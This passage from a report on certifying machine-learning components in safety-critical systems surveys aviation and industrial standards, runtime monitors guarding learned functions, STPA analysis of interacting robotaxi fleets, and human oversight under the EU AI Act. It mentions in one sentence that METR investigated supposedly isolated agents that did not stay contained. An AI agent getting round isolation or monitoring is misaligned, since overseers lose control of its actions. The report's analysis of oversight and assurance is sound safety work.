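According to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026), such a tool may need no qualification of its own if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If safety work relies on unverified outputs, the tool needs qualification in proportion to the risk. A test generator would therefore need less evidence if engineers reproduce the failures it finds by hand than a critic would if nobody checks its "safe" verdicts.

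For industry in general, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, distinguishes three uses of AI. AI can work inside a safety function, as in a learned monitor. A conventional safety function can guard equipment that AI controls, as in Simplex. Developers can also use AI to design and develop safety functions. As a technical report, TR 5469 describes methods but imposes no requirements. Its planned successor, TS 22440, would add requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* extends the third use to "design, develop and verify", which would explicitly bring machine learning that checks a safety function within scope. TS 22440 was still a draft in April 2026, when ISO/IEC closed comments on the part containing examples.

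Aviation is stricter. Designers give each item of software or hardware an assurance level based on how bad its failure could be, from A (catastrophic) through B (hazardous) and C (major) to E (no effect on safety). In a 2024 concept paper, EASA said it would initially accept learned components only at level C or below, because experience is limited and some methods of showing compliance at the highest levels do not exist yet.

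EASA also prevents designers from using redundancy to avoid this limit. In conventional aircraft, designers can often give two independent, redundant items lower assurance levels than a single item would need. EASA does not allow such reductions for items inside a learned component, so adding a second neural network does not lower the required level. This is sensible given the evidence on correlated errors.

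The same paper requires developers to estimate conservatively how often a learned component fails. In aviation, conventional software needs no such estimate. Assessors treat only hardware as failing at random and rely on a rigorous development process to keep software errors rare enough.

Developers can monitor a learned component's output and switch to a traditional backup. EASA accepts this as a remedy for gaps in explainability and in the assurance of the learning process, but not for an incomplete safety assessment. It also mentions the idea of licensing AI agents, as states license pilots. Goodloe doubts that this would work yet, because a pilot's licence also depends on maturity and a long apprenticeship, and nobody knows what the equivalent would be for a neural network.

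An industry standard with similar limits is nearly finished. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes a draft that covers only supervised learning completed before deployment. The draft also stops at level C for aircraft, but goes one step further than EASA for ground systems such as air-traffic control. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. The target publication date has moved from June 2026 to 31 December, according to EUROCAE's *WG-114*.

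ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) is the drone industry's version of Simplex. It requires assurance for the safety monitor, the switch, the recovery function and an "input manager" that checks incoming data, but not for the complex function they guard, which may be a neural network. Developers can upgrade the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval, because the safety argument doesn't rely on it.

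The guarantee holds only where the monitors and the recovery functions both work. If the monitors cover 95% of operating conditions and the recovery functions 90%, the overlap could be as small as 85%. The input manager may accept unassured data after checking it for consistency, for example by comparing a position reading with the drone's known speed. Such a check can catch a position that jumps by a kilometre, but it can't catch a learned detector's failure to report a person.

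| Document | Status in December 2026 | Can a learned part earn safety credit? | Does it reach beyond one product? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | Third edition, March 2023 | Yes, if the safety case supports it | Only as the product's environment |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published December 2024 | Yes, with evidence about its safety properties | Partly: outside AI that affects the vehicle's safety |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published January 2024; successor in draft | It describes this use but sets no requirements | It deals with safety functions and the equipment they protect |
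| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Guidance from March 2024 | Yes, up to level C | Each applicant assesses its own system |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Draft | Yes, up to level C | It covers single systems and items of equipment |
| ASTM F3269 | Active since 2021 | Not the guarded function; the guards need assurance | Several guarded functions, if they never control the same output |

The aviation limits could also change. EASA (2026) opened a proposed third issue of its paper for comment until August. The draft adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. EASA has also begun to turn its guidance into rules. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications in response to the EU's AI Act. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* that a second proposal in 2026 would apply the specifications to each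 field of aviation.

### The interactions that nobody owns

The right-hand column of the table is the weak one. ISO comes closest to covering a system-of-systems, because ISO/PAS 8800 includes interactions with AI outside the vehicle, but only if they affect that vehicle's own safety. A robotaxi that stops in front of a fire station without hurting anyone is safe by this standard, even if it blocks a fire engine from leaving.

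ASTM's condition for combining guarded functions fails in a similar way if applied to traffic. Two cars would count as independent because each has its own brakes and they never control the same output. But they can still block each other because they share a street.

A maker can therefore meet every requirement in the table and leave the interaction claim unsupported. In the service with the backlog of confirmation requests, the cars and the staff each did their jobs. After such a failure, Dstl's question of which system is at fault has no obvious answer, so no company has a clear duty to change anything.

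Separate update schedules widen the gap. Senator Markey's comparison covered seven American companies that operated autonomous vehicles. If all seven shared a city and each updated its software every six weeks, there would be about 61 updates a year, or a new combination of versions every six days. Testing each update against each of the six other fleets would take about 364 joint tests a year, almost one a day.

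### Hazard analysis of the whole

Engineers can look for dangerous interactions before anyone builds a joint simulator. Nancy Leveson, co-author of the experiment with 27 programs, developed a method for this called systems-theoretic process analysis, or STPA. It treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when every component works. Analysts take four steps:

1. They name the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
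2. They draw a diagram of who can command what, and what information comes back.
3. For each command, they ask how it could be unsafe.
4. They look for the causes of each unsafe command, and write requirements to prevent them.

Take the order that California officials can give to clear an area of driverless cars during an emergency. STPA considers four ways in which a command can be unsafe:

| Problem with the command | Example |
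|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The official reaches one company but not its rival |
| Giving it creates a hazard | Both fleets leave by the same street and block the fire engine |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The cars have already queued behind the engine |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | Cars return while hoses still lie across the road |

When both fleets leave by the same street, each may still obey the order within the required two minutes, so no test of either fleet alone would reveal a fault. The analysis leads to a requirement that neither company would write for itself, such as a separate exit route for each fleet.

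STPA mainly takes expert time, and the experts have to come from every organisation in the diagram. Five organisations with ten commands each have 50 commands, which produce 200 questions in the third step and 1,225 pairs that might conflict. The result is only as complete as the diagram. It contains no probabilities, so STPA can show what the interaction claim has to cover but cannot supply the figure of 4 events. Learned components make the last step harder, where analysts ask what a controller wrongly took to be true. Analysts can list the mistakes a neural network might make about its surroundings, but not how likely it is to make them.

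### Other ways to fill the gap

A designated integrator, such as a city transport agency, could be responsible for the interaction claim. It would need the power to demand software for joint tests and to hold back updates. Defence has a partial model in its "acknowledged" systems-of-systems, whose managers can change the parts only by agreement. The burden goes well beyond running 364 tests a year. Companies would have to give copies of their software to an outsider, and an agency that approved a combination might share the blame if it failed. Delaying an update that fixes a serious fault can also be dangerous. The integrator would therefore need a fast route for urgent fixes, even though these updates have the least time for testing.

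Sharing incident data is cheaper. Suppose cars from five companies get into a particular kind of stand-off ten times a year, with two companies involved each time. Each company sees four a year on average and may dismiss them as bad luck, while anyone with data on all ten would see a pattern. EASA wants organisations to give suppliers, users and other third parties a way to report risks in an AI system, and to open safety-related systems to external audits. Goodloe recommends the equivalent of an aircraft's black box for learned systems, but warns that it helps mainly after an accident and does little for assurance beforehand.

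Investigating an interaction requires recordings from both sides, with matching clocks and definitions. Companies have reasons to withhold these recordings, which could help competitors or support a lawsuit. All seven operators in the Senate comparison declined to reveal even how often their remote staff step in. Voluntary sharing is therefore likely to leave out the most useful records, and a regulator would probably have to require them.

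An assurance case can also change during operation. Developers attach a measurable limit to each subclaim, compare it with data from the road, and withdraw the claim if the data breach the limit. EASA proposes a similar process called "continuous safety assessment", in which organisations watch for trends that erode safety margins.

How fast this works depends on the size of the fleet. In the worked example, the monitor should miss about five dangerous paths per 100,000 hours. Ten misses would be suspicious, because chance alone would produce ten or more only about 3% of the time. A fleet of 3,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day reaches 100,000 hours in just over three days. A fleet of 30 cars needs 11 months, and by then its software has probably changed several times. Someone also has to find the missed paths, which by definition raised no alarm. Many will come to light only through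 crashes or near-crashes, so collecting the evidence puts the public at some risk.

The method suits interactions because all the current versions operate together only on the road. But the company that owns the assurance case can withdraw only its own cars, so it may have to do so even when a rival's update caused the problem.

Finally, authorities could limit which systems may connect. They might allow lorries to form a convoy only if their runtime contracts match, or forbid software agents from different companies to exchange instructions without a person's approval. This narrows the interaction claim rather than adding support for it. Preventing a connection also loses its benefits, such as the fuel that a close convoy saves. Limits depend on enforcement, as METR's investigation of supposedly isolated agents showed, and they don't prevent physical interaction. Two cars at the same junction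 still affect each other unless one is kept off the street.

None of these measures replaces the others. STPA and shared records are the natural starting point because neither requires giving anyone new power to approve software. An integrator becomes worthwhile where those records show that interactions cause serious harm.

### Human oversight as a legal requirement

Article 14 of the EU AI Act also requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems, to reduce the risks that remain despite technical safeguards. The Act's obligations take effect in phases, and in aviation they have to fit with existing safety law.

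One reason for such a rule is that a person may recognise a situation that is missing from every training set, and so catch mistakes that several learned checkers share. Another is the need for judgement and responsibility. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) includes judgements about justice and fairness among an overseer's tasks, and no monitor can settle those by measurement. It defines oversight as a deliberate activity, so someone has to assign it to particular people, train them, and give them the means to intervene. It measures the success of oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

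The objection is that people cannot follow systems of this speed and size. Suppose each of 3,000 robotaxis plans ten paths a second, and a person needs ten seconds to judge one. Reviewing every path would take 300,000 people working at once. People can check slower work, however. For example, a radiologist can compare an AI system's report with the brain scan it describes and correct an error before anyone treats the patient.

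Gaube and colleagues concede that overseers can miss errors, intervene badly or add their own biases, and that in some settings oversight may not be humanly possible. They worry most about the illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do it. EASA likewise warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

One answer is to stop having people oversee each decision. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight from systemic oversight, where developers study many results together and redesign or retrain the system, and from compliance oversight, where officers enforce rules and contracts. Two people can review a sample of 300 drives in a week, even though 300,000 people could barely keep up with the paths. EASA's levels of automation make a similar distinction. At Level 2, the user must be able to intervene in every decision,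 while at Level 3 the user can override the system only when safety requires it. For example, one Level 3 operator might supervise a fleet of drones and end a single flight after an alert.

This answers the objection about scale but gives up the chance to stop most individual errors. It also leaves the overseers dependent on machines. The drone fleet's operator acts on alerts, and if those come from a learned monitor, the operator will miss whatever the monitor misses. Human oversight can then count as an independent layer in the assurance case only if people also examine some of the flights that raised no alert.

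Overseeing one system is also not the same as overseeing a combination of systems. Gaube and colleagues note that effective oversight may have to extend across several organisations, with clear tasks for each. In a hospital, a compliance officer can use patients' reports to order the retraining of a model. When Waymo and Zoox cars share a street, each company's staff can stop its own cars. In California, an official can order both fleets to leave, but only during an emergency.
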